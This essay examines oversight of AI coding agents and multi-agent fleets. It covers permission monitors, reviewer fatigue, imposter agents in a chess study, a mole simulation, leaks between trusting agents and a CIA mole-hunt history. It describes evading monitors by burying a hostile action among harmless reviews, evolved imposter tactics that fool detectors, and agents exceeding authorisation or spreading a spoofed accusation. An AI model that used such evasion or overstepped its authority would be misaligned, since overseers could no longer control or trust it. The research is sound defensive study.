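Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while improving accuracy can reduce both. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan) makes this distinction, and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of each.

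They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on software tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as deleting old files without saying whose. The monitors approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's monitor blocked 46% of the unauthorised actions and 37% of the authorised ones, so a block had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Those two percentages come from only 24 and 52 actions, respectively, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

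The researchers then sent the same requests to a stronger model. For Claude Code, this only made the system more suspicious, because the stronger model refused every second-stage question and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating in each request what the agent was allowed to change worked much better. Claude Code's monitor now missed 8% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 2% of the authorised ones, which raises the likelihood ratio of a block to more than 40. Both error rates also fell for the other two products. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read, so the monitors had lacked the information they needed. However, the added statements were complete and correct because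 the researchers took them from the answer key, and real users will leave things out. The tasks also involved no hostile agents.

Monitors and users can also lack information about what a command will do. In a case from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asked for a database update, and auto mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables. A trial run revealed the deletion because the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a request that gave little idea of its effect.

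### How well people review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

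The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). As sessions went on, the share of dangerous commands the testers stopped fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Human review would have added little to auto mode here. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped only six, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the monitor missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

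Anthropic was testing its own product, a week before making it the default for most subscribers. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own systems might be more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over a session, since testers who approve requests quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

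Evidence from real use is consistent with the study. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the study's because users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

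*Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's current documentation, still recommends manual approval for sensitive work. This is reasonable if the user reads each request carefully. The testers' results suggest many people won't, at least when most requests are routine.

### Too many alarms create misses

A more sensitive monitor can make an organisation less safe if its extra alarms tire the reviewers. Suppose reviewers tire as the testers did. If a monitor flags 83% of hostile actions, and raises few enough alarms that reviewers stop 17% of the hostile actions it flags, they stop 14% of all hostile actions. A more sensitive monitor might flag 93%, but if the extra alarms mean that reviewers stop only 5% of those, they stop less than 5% of all hostile actions.

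Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 agent actions. The simulation penalized the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. When the reviewer never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything for review. Turan attributes this to the 50-to-1 ratio, but the base rate also matters, because two-thirds of the actions were risky enough to need approval or blocking.

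Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires, starting out perfect for 25 reviews and becoming two percentage points less reliable with each later one, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The assumption also seems to overstate how reliable reviewers are, since Anthropic's testers, even early in their sessions, stopped a slightly smaller share of dangerous commands than the simulated reviewer did at its minimum.

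An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by surrounding a hostile action with harmless ones that also trigger reviews. In Turan's simulation, an attack surrounded by 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success when the monitor sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the monitor sent only 26%, the attack always failed with 50 harmless actions, but it eventually succeeded with enough of them.

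The obvious remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Asking about larger units of work also helps. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting, which suggests they read the plans.

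*When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) presents a model for timing reviews. It compares the time a check takes with the time needed to find and correct an error later and redo the affected work. In a study of 48 people supervising agents, checks timed this way shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. For reviewers who do this work all day, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends shifts and rotation between tasks.

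Fewer requests do not guarantee more careful answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a system in which users wrote rules about what an agent could do without asking. These users then saw fewer requests for actions that exceeded the task, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133. People may also defer to an agent when they aren't tired. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that had been randomly assigned a preference between reasonable options. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

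## Deciding whether agents should watch one another

An overseer who is short of human reviewers could ask the agents to watch each other. Agents in a fleet already read one another's messages, code and files, and warning them about traitors takes only a sentence or two in their instructions. The overseer could instead use a monitor that reads the same material but takes no part in the work. Agents that suspect their colleagues still have to work with them, and the suspicion can damage the work even if every colleague is honest.

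### A chess team that expects an imposter

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) compared the two arrangements in chess. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against Stockfish, a chess engine, set to the strength of a national-level player. On each turn the team chose from four moves, ranging from the best available to a very bad one, without knowing which was which. Each agent analysed one move, read the other three analyses and recommended a move. The team then voted. In some games one agent was an imposter, instructed to argue for a weak move while sounding sincere.

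Chess suits this kind of experiment because an engine can measure the value of every decision in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means the team is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn, and +300 is worth about a bishop or a knight. The researchers scored the position after each side had played 20 moves beyond the opening, and took the median of 20 games for each condition. A single agent finished level with the engine, at 0, while a team of four honest agents reached +198.

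| Median score in centipawns | No imposter | Imposter with early tactics | Imposter with evolved tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | +198 | −116 | −284.5 |
| Agents warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 | +72 | +145 |
| Outside detector's scores shown to agents | +93 | not tested | +30.5 |
| Warning and scores together | +33 | not tested | +31.5 |
| Outside detector silently removes suspects | not tested | not tested | +262 |

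The evolved tactics came from an automated search that kept whatever did the most damage and best escaped detection.

When there was no imposter, the warning lowered the team's score by about one and a half pawns. It also made the agents produce 57% more thinking tokens, the pieces of text in which a model reasons before it answers. The warning said only that an imposter might be present, but the agents behaved as if one certainly was. Honest agents accused each other, and one found its own reasoning so absurd that it concluded it must be the imposter. In other games, the researchers replaced one agent with an honest but much weaker model. An unwarned team still did fairly well, scoring +91. In one game with a warning, all three stronger agents called the weak player's analysis deceptive.

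Warned teams scored slightly higher with a weak player (+64) than without one, and higher still with an evolved imposter (+145). Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that suspicion does less harm when it has an obvious target. But chance may explain much of this pattern, because medians of 20 games are unstable. The games in which agents saw a detector's scores just before voting illustrate this instability. Across the two sets of games without an imposter, the agents played 17 of the very bad moves. In 16 of those cases, most of the team had already recommended the move before the detector's scores appeared, so the scores can't explain those blunders. The blunders account for most of the difference in move quality between the +198 team and the +93 team.

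The extra thinking is stronger evidence of the warning's effect than the lost pawns are. Warned agents used about 237 thinking tokens on each vote, compared with 133 for unwarned agents. They chose the best move about as often (67% versus 65% of the time), though serious errors rose from 0.8% of moves to 2%.

With an imposter present, results improved from −284.5 without a warning to +145 with one, but this benefit is also less certain than it looks because the imposter played by different rules in the two sets of games. In the unwarned games it could start from any of the four moves, while in the warned games it always started from a good or decent one and had to talk the team out of it. Warned agents were only slightly harder to fool. They adopted 17.5% of the bad moves the imposter pushed, compared with 19.7% for unwarned agents.

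Taken at face value, the medians imply that a warning loses 151.5 centipawns when every agent is honest and gains 429.5 when one is not. By the earlier rule for weighing false alarms against misses, the warning is worthwhile only if the chance that the team contains an imposter is above 26%. Measured by average loss per move, the warning adds 6.8 centipawns of loss without an imposter and saves 8.4 with one, which raises the required chance to about 45%. Few organisations have reason to think that even a quarter of their agent teams contain an imposter. The threshold would be much lower where a subverted agent could do far more damage than losing a chess game, as long as the warning prevented that damage.

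### Judging and acting from outside

A judge outside the team still has to be good at spotting imposters. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the agents themselves ran on, complete records of the discussions and asked it to identify the imposters. It caught 52 of 132 and wrongly accused 22 honest agents. It usually cleared agents that seemed to argue in good faith for a plausible move, which is how the imposters had been told to argue. Many of the honest agents it accused had changed their minds after reading the other agents' analyses, as the discussion was meant to let them do.

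A much smaller model did better after training on labelled examples of imposters. It read the agents' messages, estimated the probability that each agent was the imposter, and flagged any agent above 50%. It flagged evolved imposters, whose tactics were not in its training data, on 34% of their turns. In games without an imposter, it raised one false flag in 3,184 chances. At those rates, the detector was about 1,000 times more likely to flag an imposter than an honest agent. This figure is rough because it rests on a single false flag, and the true false-flag rate could be five times as high.

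When the agents saw the detector's probability scores, they often misunderstood them. In games without an imposter, the scores were nearly always zero for everyone. Unwarned agents mentioned the scores in their reasoning for only about 9% of their votes. In 28% of those votes, they took the scores as intended, as reassurance that nobody was cheating. In 29%, they took a zero as proof that a colleague was good at chess. In 15%, they took the scores as ratings of the moves, and in 10% they read them backwards, with zero marking an imposter. Among warned agents, 13% reasoned that they must be the imposter because everyone else had been cleared.

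The scores also discouraged dissent. The share of agents that disagreed with the majority but gave in at the vote rose from 37% without the scores to 77% with them. Among dissenters who had recommended the best move, the number giving in rose from 8 of 26 to 22 of 26. The report's wording probably contributed, because it included an instruction to prefer moves backed by colleagues the detector rated trustworthy. When the detector rates everyone trustworthy, this amounts to telling agents to follow the majority. But removing the instruction did not improve the team's results against an imposter.

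The best result came from excluding an agent for the rest of the game, without telling the others, as soon as the detector's probability for that agent exceeded 50%. The median rose to +262, which Le Mercier and colleagues regard as virtually equivalent to an honest team's +198.

A detector that misses two-thirds of an imposter's turns can still work here because it needs to flag the imposter only once. If it has an independent 34% chance of doing so on each turn, the chance of at least one flag within k turns is 1 − 0.66^k, or 71% after three turns and 94% after seven. False flags accumulate in the same way, but at one per 796 team turns they would remove an honest agent in only about 2.5% of 20-turn games. In the games with silent removal, the detector removed one honest agent, after the imposter was already gone.

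The imposters lasted longer than the formula predicts. A 34% chance per turn implies an average wait of about three turns, but removal took seven. The turns are not independent, because each imposter kept the same tactics for a whole game, and tactics that fool the detector once tend to fool it again. The paper also reports that the detector removed the imposter in 89% of games, which is impossible with exactly 20 games (18 would be 90%).

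The comparison between −284.5 and +262 is also flawed because the imposter was the same agent throughout each game with silent removal, but a random agent each turn in the undefended games. A permanent imposter is easier to deal with, since one removal ends the problem. The fairest comparison for silent removal is with games that also had a permanent imposter, but where agents saw the highest score each colleague had received so far. Those teams reached only +46.5, so acting on the detector's judgement seems to work better than reporting it. Silencing a suspect for one turn at a time left the team at −171.5.

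Removal also did little harm here because a chess team can spare a player and the remaining agents were honest. It would help much less in a fleet whose shared weights were bad, because every replacement would have the same fault. When work depends on the flagged agent, a gentler response may be more suitable.

Keeping the judgement outside the discussion has a lasting advantage, because an imposter that can read every accusation and the reasons for it can adjust, while one facing a silent detector learns only that it has been removed. But detectors go out of date. A simple detector based on pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on the early tactics and 0.02 on the evolved ones. The researchers designed their own detector to adjust to new tactics from 20 labelled examples, which improved its accuracy on 43 of 62 sets of tactics. Half of those examples have to come from a known imposter, so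 an organisation that has never confirmed one would have to stage its own.

All these results come from one model playing one game, in teams of four with at most one imposter. Le Mercier and colleagues expect the same kinds of failure in other teams of identical agents, but don't claim that the numbers would match.

### How suspicion spreads and fades

Agents also check each other's work when they haven't been warned about imposters, because colleagues make mistakes. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this by charging agents for each check. Four agents try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password, and each solves an arithmetic puzzle that yields one part. An agent can see which colleagues have endorsed an answer to another puzzle, but it must spend one of its four coins to see that puzzle and solve it independently.

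In each round an agent can buy a check, pass, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents who escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

Three of the agents were copies of the model being tested. The fourth followed a script that made its answers right or wrong in chosen games. Because some models are more cautious than others, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and measured trust by how much less the model checked than that version did. This measure has the advantage of relying on what agents give up in order to check, since they can say they trust another agent without giving up anything.

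With a partner that was always right, the four more capable models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than at baseline. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.9 to 1.3. Two smaller models changed much less. GPT-5.4-mini went from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 6.2 to 5.7.

This trust saves effort, but a patient mole would exploit it. The partner in Chen's study was only unreliable and didn't time its wrong answers to do the most harm. When it failed twice after three good games, the capable models started checking again, and Opus, for example, rose to 2.5 checks a game. That could be too late against a real mole, which might need only one opportunity.

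Models differed in whom they checked after a failure. When the partner's only mistake came in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that partner, up from 7% at baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus aimed about a quarter of its checks at the partner, the same share as if it had spread them evenly over the four puzzles. Opus made about 0.8 more checks per game than when the partner never failed, and roughly half of the extra checks went to the puzzles of colleagues who had made no mistakes.

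Chen compares this to collective punishment. Some of it may be reasonable, because the agents have to infer who was wrong from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death, and a wrong password doesn't reveal which of its four parts was at fault. Chen puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same group as Opus, but the evidence for Sonnet is weaker. After one early failure, Sonnet made 2.2 checks a game, the same as with a perfect partner.

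The timing of failures also affected how long suspicion lasted. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner when the partner failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% when the same two failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. After the consecutive failures, Opus was still aiming 55% of its checks at the partner in the last three games of the run, at least seven games after the second failure.

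Chen suggests that agents carry a short summary of past games, and that two failures together are easier to summarize as the work of a bad partner than two separate ones. Part of the difference may come from the averaging, since the figures for separated failures include three games played before the second failure. Each schedule also had only ten runs per model. If the pattern holds in real fleets, several failures in a short time, for example from a faulty update, could lead other agents to keep re-checking an agent's output long after it has been repaired.

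Longer memories may slow recovery further. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven models played four repeated games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the agents could see more past rounds. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, and 21% when it could see the last 80. An occasional hostile move leads to retaliation, and agents with long memories can still see both many rounds later. In the other ten combinations, the agents cooperated at least 95% of the time at every memory length.

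Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the memory's contents matter as well as its length. Overseers can use this because they can edit an agent's memory, unlike an employee's. Once an investigation has cleared an agent, overseers could remove the accusation from its colleagues' notes, or add the outcome, and keep the full record outside the team.

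In Chen's experiment, the model that checked most did worst. Across the games with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks a game and its agents survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of Flash's deaths.

That result depends heavily on the rules, which kill an agent whenever the team delays. The survival rates and causes of death imply that volunteering a wrong password killed only about 0.6% of Flash's agents per game, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1's. In work where a wrong action is disastrous and a delay is merely annoying, Flash's caution could be the better policy. Flash is also one of the weaker models, so its poor results may have causes other than distrust. The experiment does show that compulsory checking can do more harm than misplaced trust when decisions are urgent.

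### Checks that cost more than they can save

Chen's game has no calculated best amount of checking against which to judge the models. For the test in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) could calculate the best choice at each step, because the scenarios state every cost and probability. In each of the 324 scenarios, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or take over.

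The value of a check is the expected cost of carrying on without it minus the expected cost of carrying on with its result. The check is worth buying only if that value is higher than the fee. A check has no value if its result could not change the next decision, even if it reveals a lot about the partner.

In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, so the team would lose about 0.25 by testing. Six of the seven models bought the test.

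Unnecessary testing was common in the 74 scenarios where a model could test either of two partners before possibly replacing one. Testing was a mistake in 32 of them, but Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of those and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. Some models also skipped tests they should have bought. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so eight times in the other 42 scenarios, where a test was worth its fee.

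Models could respond to evidence in the right direction and still be too cautious. In a scenario about contracts, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based one after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective guarantee after a failure. An overseer who checked only whether the agents reacted to a failure would have missed this excess caution.

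Better information about the partners did not reliably help. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partners, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. The chess agents had similar trouble with a detector's probabilities. In both cases, an agent with an accurate estimate still had to work out how to act on it.

Overseers can sometimes get the evidence they need by changing how they divide the work, without a separate check. In one scenario, a team could reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost, but it revealed only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which led to better decisions later and reduced the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 reserved both routes,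 and it generally missed this kind of evidence. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, it always bought a useful audit when one was offered but always ignored similar information it could have gained from ordinary work. Tasks that keep each agent's contribution separate therefore let an overseer build a record of each agent's reliability without accusing any of them.

Only some models over-check, and the problem may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios. But it was given the costs and probabilities, and its partners could make mistakes but weren't trying to deceive it. An agent in a real fleet would have to guess how likely its colleagues are to be subverted, and a hostile colleague could prepare for the check.

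### When colleagues suspect the wrong agent

Mutual suspicion might still be worthwhile if it identified the subverted agent. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulates an office of 100 employees, all played by one small language model. The employees post messages to shared channels and can name a colleague they suspect. In most runs, one employee is a mole told to steal information secretly. Some moles are also told to be cautious and unremarkable.

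Before running the simulation, Ferrel registered a prediction that the mole would attract more suspicion than a randomly chosen innocent employee. Instead, the median mole had no accusers, while the median innocent employee had two.

The finding has serious weaknesses. The first is that the mole was compared with innocent employees from separate runs that had no mole. If employees make fewer accusations of any kind when a mole is present, the same gap would appear even if they suspected the mole as much as they suspected one another. Comparing the mole with innocent colleagues in the same run would have avoided this problem.

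Ferrel attributes the result to the mole's caution, but the 40 moles in the comparison include some that were not told to be cautious. Ferrel also concludes that systems in which suspicion passes from colleague to colleague are counterproductive. The comparison did not test such a system, because it used only runs in which employees could not see each other's suspicions.

A separate detector in the simulation ranked employees by how suspiciously they behaved. Moles who were not told to be cautious had a median rank of 51 out of 100, no better than chance. Ferrel found that telling moles to be cautious barely changed their rank, but the detector was already so inaccurate that caution could hardly have made it worse. The simulation also ran on a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Ferrel had not completed a planned check with a second model. Messages were spread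 far more evenly among the employees than in real company email, and Ferrel acknowledges this as a reason not to apply the result to real organisations.

The explanation behind the result is still plausible, and the chess study gives it some support. Suspicious chess agents turned on a weak player, and the Gemini judge turned on agents that had changed their minds. These were all honest agents that stood out. A capable mole tries not to stand out, so a rising number of accusations may mainly identify clumsy or unusual agents.

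### What trusting agents give away

Agents that never suspect each other can leak a lot of information. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) paired an agent that holds sensitive information with one that needs help on a task. For example, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team, and the other agent has everyone's salary and home address. The researchers set the trust that the agent holding the information had in its partner to low, medium or high, and recorded how often it disclosed more than the task required.

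With the DeepSeek model, such leaks rose from 12% of conversations at low trust to 50% at high trust. With Llama-3-8B, a small model, they rose from 5% to 71%. Leaks also rose with trust in the other two models.

Some of this effect is built into the experiment, because a higher trust setting loosened the rules on disclosure and encouraged more detailed answers. The paper also argues that trust helps agents finish their tasks, but the success rates it reports for Llama-3-8B are identical to that model's leak rates. The experiment is therefore better evidence that permissive settings lead agents to leak information than that trust improves their work.

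Agents disclosed too much in 41% of cases when the request was urgent or outside their normal duties, and in 20% when someone was openly impersonating a colleague. Xu and colleagues suggest that an obvious attack is easier to recognise. If so, telling agents to look out for imposters would help least with the requests that most often cause leaks, because those seem to come from a real colleague in a hurry.

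The researchers tested two defences at high trust. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents, so that none could reveal all of it, reduced DeepSeek's leaks from 50% to 39% and Llama's from 71% to 38%. Adding a guardian agent, which coaches the agent holding the information and checks its answers before they go out, reduced leaks to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama.

Neither defence requires the working agents to suspect one another, but both add messages and delay. Splitting the information also raised the measured leak rate at low trust, from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute that rise to the extra messages, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure. In their review of earlier work, they also note that defences against malicious instructions passing between agents often make the agents worse at coordinating.

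One agent's suspicion has also clearly helped another. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels and computers. One researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the same person had made the same requests of them both, and that this looked like an attempt to explore their systems. Mira agreed to stop carrying out such requests from the researcher.

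Doug's warning was about a person outside the team and described particular requests that Mira could compare with its own experience. The chess agents were told only that one of them might be a traitor, and they had nothing to check this against. This may explain why Doug's warning helped and the other mostly produced accusations, though Doug's is a single anecdote.

The same two agents also showed that their agreement can be weak evidence. Another researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an imposter had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story, which was false, and congratulated each other on catching it. But they had checked it by asking the owner's chat account, which the email said was stolen. If the email had been true, the imposter could have given them the same reassurance.

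Warnings between agents can also spread lies. In a later test, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash, said that a named man was trying to harm the owner and many others, and told Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash sent the accusation to its email contacts, and within minutes members of the laboratory were asking about it. A subverted agent could send similar warnings to turn other agents against an honest one.

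An overseer could keep much of the benefit of a warning like Doug's by having agents report concerns to an outside monitor instead of to each other, and attach the suspicious request. The monitor could search other agents' logs for the same request, and would have found the one to Mira. It could also have asked Ash's owner about the alleged threat through a separate channel before anyone else heard of it.

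## Judging the evidence against a suspect

Checking an accusation is useful only if the check could show it to be false. In the 1960s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence (protecting an agency from enemy spies), pursued suspicions that no check could have removed. His mole hunt found no mole and harmed loyal officers, largely because of how he and his staff reasoned about evidence.

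### The defector and the master plan

Angleton had good reasons to expect moles. During the Second World War he had seen the British catch nearly all of Germany's agents in Britain and use many of them to feed Germany false information. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer he often met in Washington, turned out to be a Soviet spy and fled to Moscow in 1963. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, the CIA's chief historian, Robarge (2009), considers Angleton justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too.

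But Angleton had only one source in his search, Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer who defected in December 1961. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) uses classified CIA studies to trace how Golitsyn's story grew. At first he knew of one spy connected with the CIA, code-named Sasha, who had worked in Germany. He ruled out any KGB agent at the level of a country desk or higher. From late 1962 he described a vast program of Soviet deception, which he and Angleton called the Master Plan. By October 1964 he had named five CIA employees as moles and said there could well be 30.

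Some of Golitsyn's ideas may have come from the CIA. In August 1962 he reportedly said that the split between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his debriefers speculated that it might be a deception, and Golitsyn soon adopted that view. Later, the CIA gave him personnel and operational files to search for suspects. Apart from Sasha, Royden writes, all his leads to moles in the CIA came from those files and his general knowledge of KGB methods, not from secrets he had learned as a KGB officer.

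Yuriy Nosenko, another KGB officer, contradicted Golitsyn. Nosenko approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and exposed a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, and a CIA cable reported that he had conclusively proved he was genuine. Golitsyn suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to lay false trails. After Nosenko defected in January 1964, the CIA confined him for more than three years, much of that time in near-total isolation, and pressed him to confess. Richard Helms, then head of CIA operations, later said that he and the director had approved this, though many accounts blame Angleton alone.

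Before Nosenko's first polygraph, someone told the examiner that Nosenko was a plant and that the aim was to break his story. His interrogators then accused him of lying in every answer. Years later, reviewers found no sign of deception in the charts for several key questions. Nosenko had lied about his rank and some other minor matters, but other supposed lies came from poor translation. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security and the FBI each concluded that he was genuine. He had supplied information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts.

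### The HONETOL investigations

In November 1964 the CIA and the FBI began HONETOL, a joint search for Golitsyn's moles. The FBI withdrew after three months. Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders* reports that about 40 officers in the CIA's Soviet Division came under suspicion and that investigators looked seriously at 14 of them. An internal CIA history puts the number of suspects at more than forty serving officers and says there were very few actual leads.

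The grounds for suspicion were thin. According to Time, they amounted to Russian origins or a surname beginning with K, because Golitsyn thought Sasha's surname did. Royden adds that Golitsyn's main suspects had all served in Berlin.

Peter Karlow fitted Golitsyn's clue about Sasha because he was born Klibanski and had served in Germany. The FBI investigated him fully and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA still pressed him to resign. A year later, Golitsyn supplied more details, which pointed to Igor Orlov, who had used the name Kopatskiy. Golitsyn's original clue had been right, but it fitted more than one person. Orlov had already stopped working for the CIA in 1961.

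Richard Kovich's career stalled although the FBI found no basis for opening an investigation. Royden thinks David Murphy, who ran the Soviet Division, became a suspect partly because he had refused to show Golitsyn some files. Murphy believed in the Master Plan, and his division had described at least 12 other Soviet sources as plants.

After Angleton's dismissal in 1974, his successors had a lawyer review the HONETOL files. The lawyer spent more than a year on them and found nothing of merit in any. Congress passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family, according to Royden. Time reports instead that three senior officials sued the agency and won six-figure sums. In Canada, the police security service forced out its counterintelligence chief, Leslie James Bennett, after Golitsyn had picked him out from its files. The Intercept's *Wilderness of Mirrors* reports that the Canadians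 eventually caught the real spy, who had no connection to Bennett. In 1993 the government cleared Bennett and paid him 150,000 Canadian dollars.

Angleton himself eventually came under suspicion. Clare Edward Petty, a mole hunter on his staff, suspected a colleague named Tennent Bagley and sent Angleton a memo about it. Months later, during a conversation about something else, Angleton suddenly said that Bagley was not a spy. Petty wondered how he could be so sure, and began to reinterpret Angleton's career. Angleton's friendship with Philby, his faith in Golitsyn and the operations he had obstructed all made sense if he was the mole. Cram (1993) writes in *Of Moles and Molehunters* that Petty decided Angleton was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent. Petty had only applied Angleton's own methods to him, and there is no evidence that Angleton was a spy.

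### Disagreement about the damage

Royden concludes that Angleton's suspicions harmed operations against the Soviet Union for almost two decades, and veterans of the period say the suspicions paralysed those operations. An officer who expects every Soviet volunteer to be a plant has little reason to recruit any. The suspicion also endangered real sources. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer, had given the CIA valuable intelligence for more than six years when Angleton decided he was a plant. South Africa, where Loginov was working undercover, learned he was a KGB spy and in 1969 handed him to West Germany for a spy swap with the East. Ten years later, a CIA review found that he had been genuine.

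Robarge warns that much of what people believe about Angleton is legend. He says several claims, including that Angleton effectively shut down Soviet operations for years, are not completely true or cannot be proved. Royden's study partly supports him. Angleton always considered Dmitriy Polyakov, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, a plant, but the CIA continued to run Polyakov in the 1960s and 1970s and found him highly productive. "Paralysed" is therefore too strong a word for the agency as a whole. Robarge still judges that Angleton did more harm than good. Besides mishandling cases, Angleton largely ignored the East German, Czech, Chinese and Cuban services.

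Helms, who became CIA director in 1966, conceded to Time that Angleton "fell in love with his agent Golitsyn". He also counted it in Angleton's favor that nobody had penetrated the CIA during Angleton's tenure, but Cram points to two people who had. One worked for Czech intelligence, which passed his material to the KGB, and the other worked for China. Even if Helms had been right, a lack of moles would be weak evidence that the hunt had worked, because it had not caught any.

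### How a theory becomes impossible to refute

Angleton's reasoning began with the 1959 arrest of Petr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been spying for the CIA. Angleton and Golitsyn concluded that a mole in the CIA had betrayed him, although he could have been caught in other ways.

A mole would also have told the KGB about Nosenko's approach in 1962. The KGB would then have let Nosenko travel abroad again only if it controlled him, so his return to Geneva in 1964 seemed to show that he was a plant. The same argument applied to anyone else who volunteered, so any help a defector gave looked like bait. Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer, exposed George Blake, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, and several others, yet Angleton never accepted that Goleniewski was genuine.

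Other sources could not correct the mistake. Several Soviet volunteers supported Nosenko's story, but his accusers assumed that anyone who vouched for him was also a plant. Golitsyn was the only KGB defector who disputed the story, so they concluded that he was the only one telling the truth. In 1969, after the official reviews had cleared Nosenko, Angleton rejected their conclusion because accepting it would have meant repudiating Golitsyn.

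Denials were equally useless to a suspect. Nosenko never confessed to being a plant, but a well-trained plant would not have confessed either. Golitsyn had reasoned that such a large deception needed spies inside the CIA to report on its effects, so the believers assumed that moles existed and asked only who they were. When years of searching turned up none, they could attribute this to the moles' skill.

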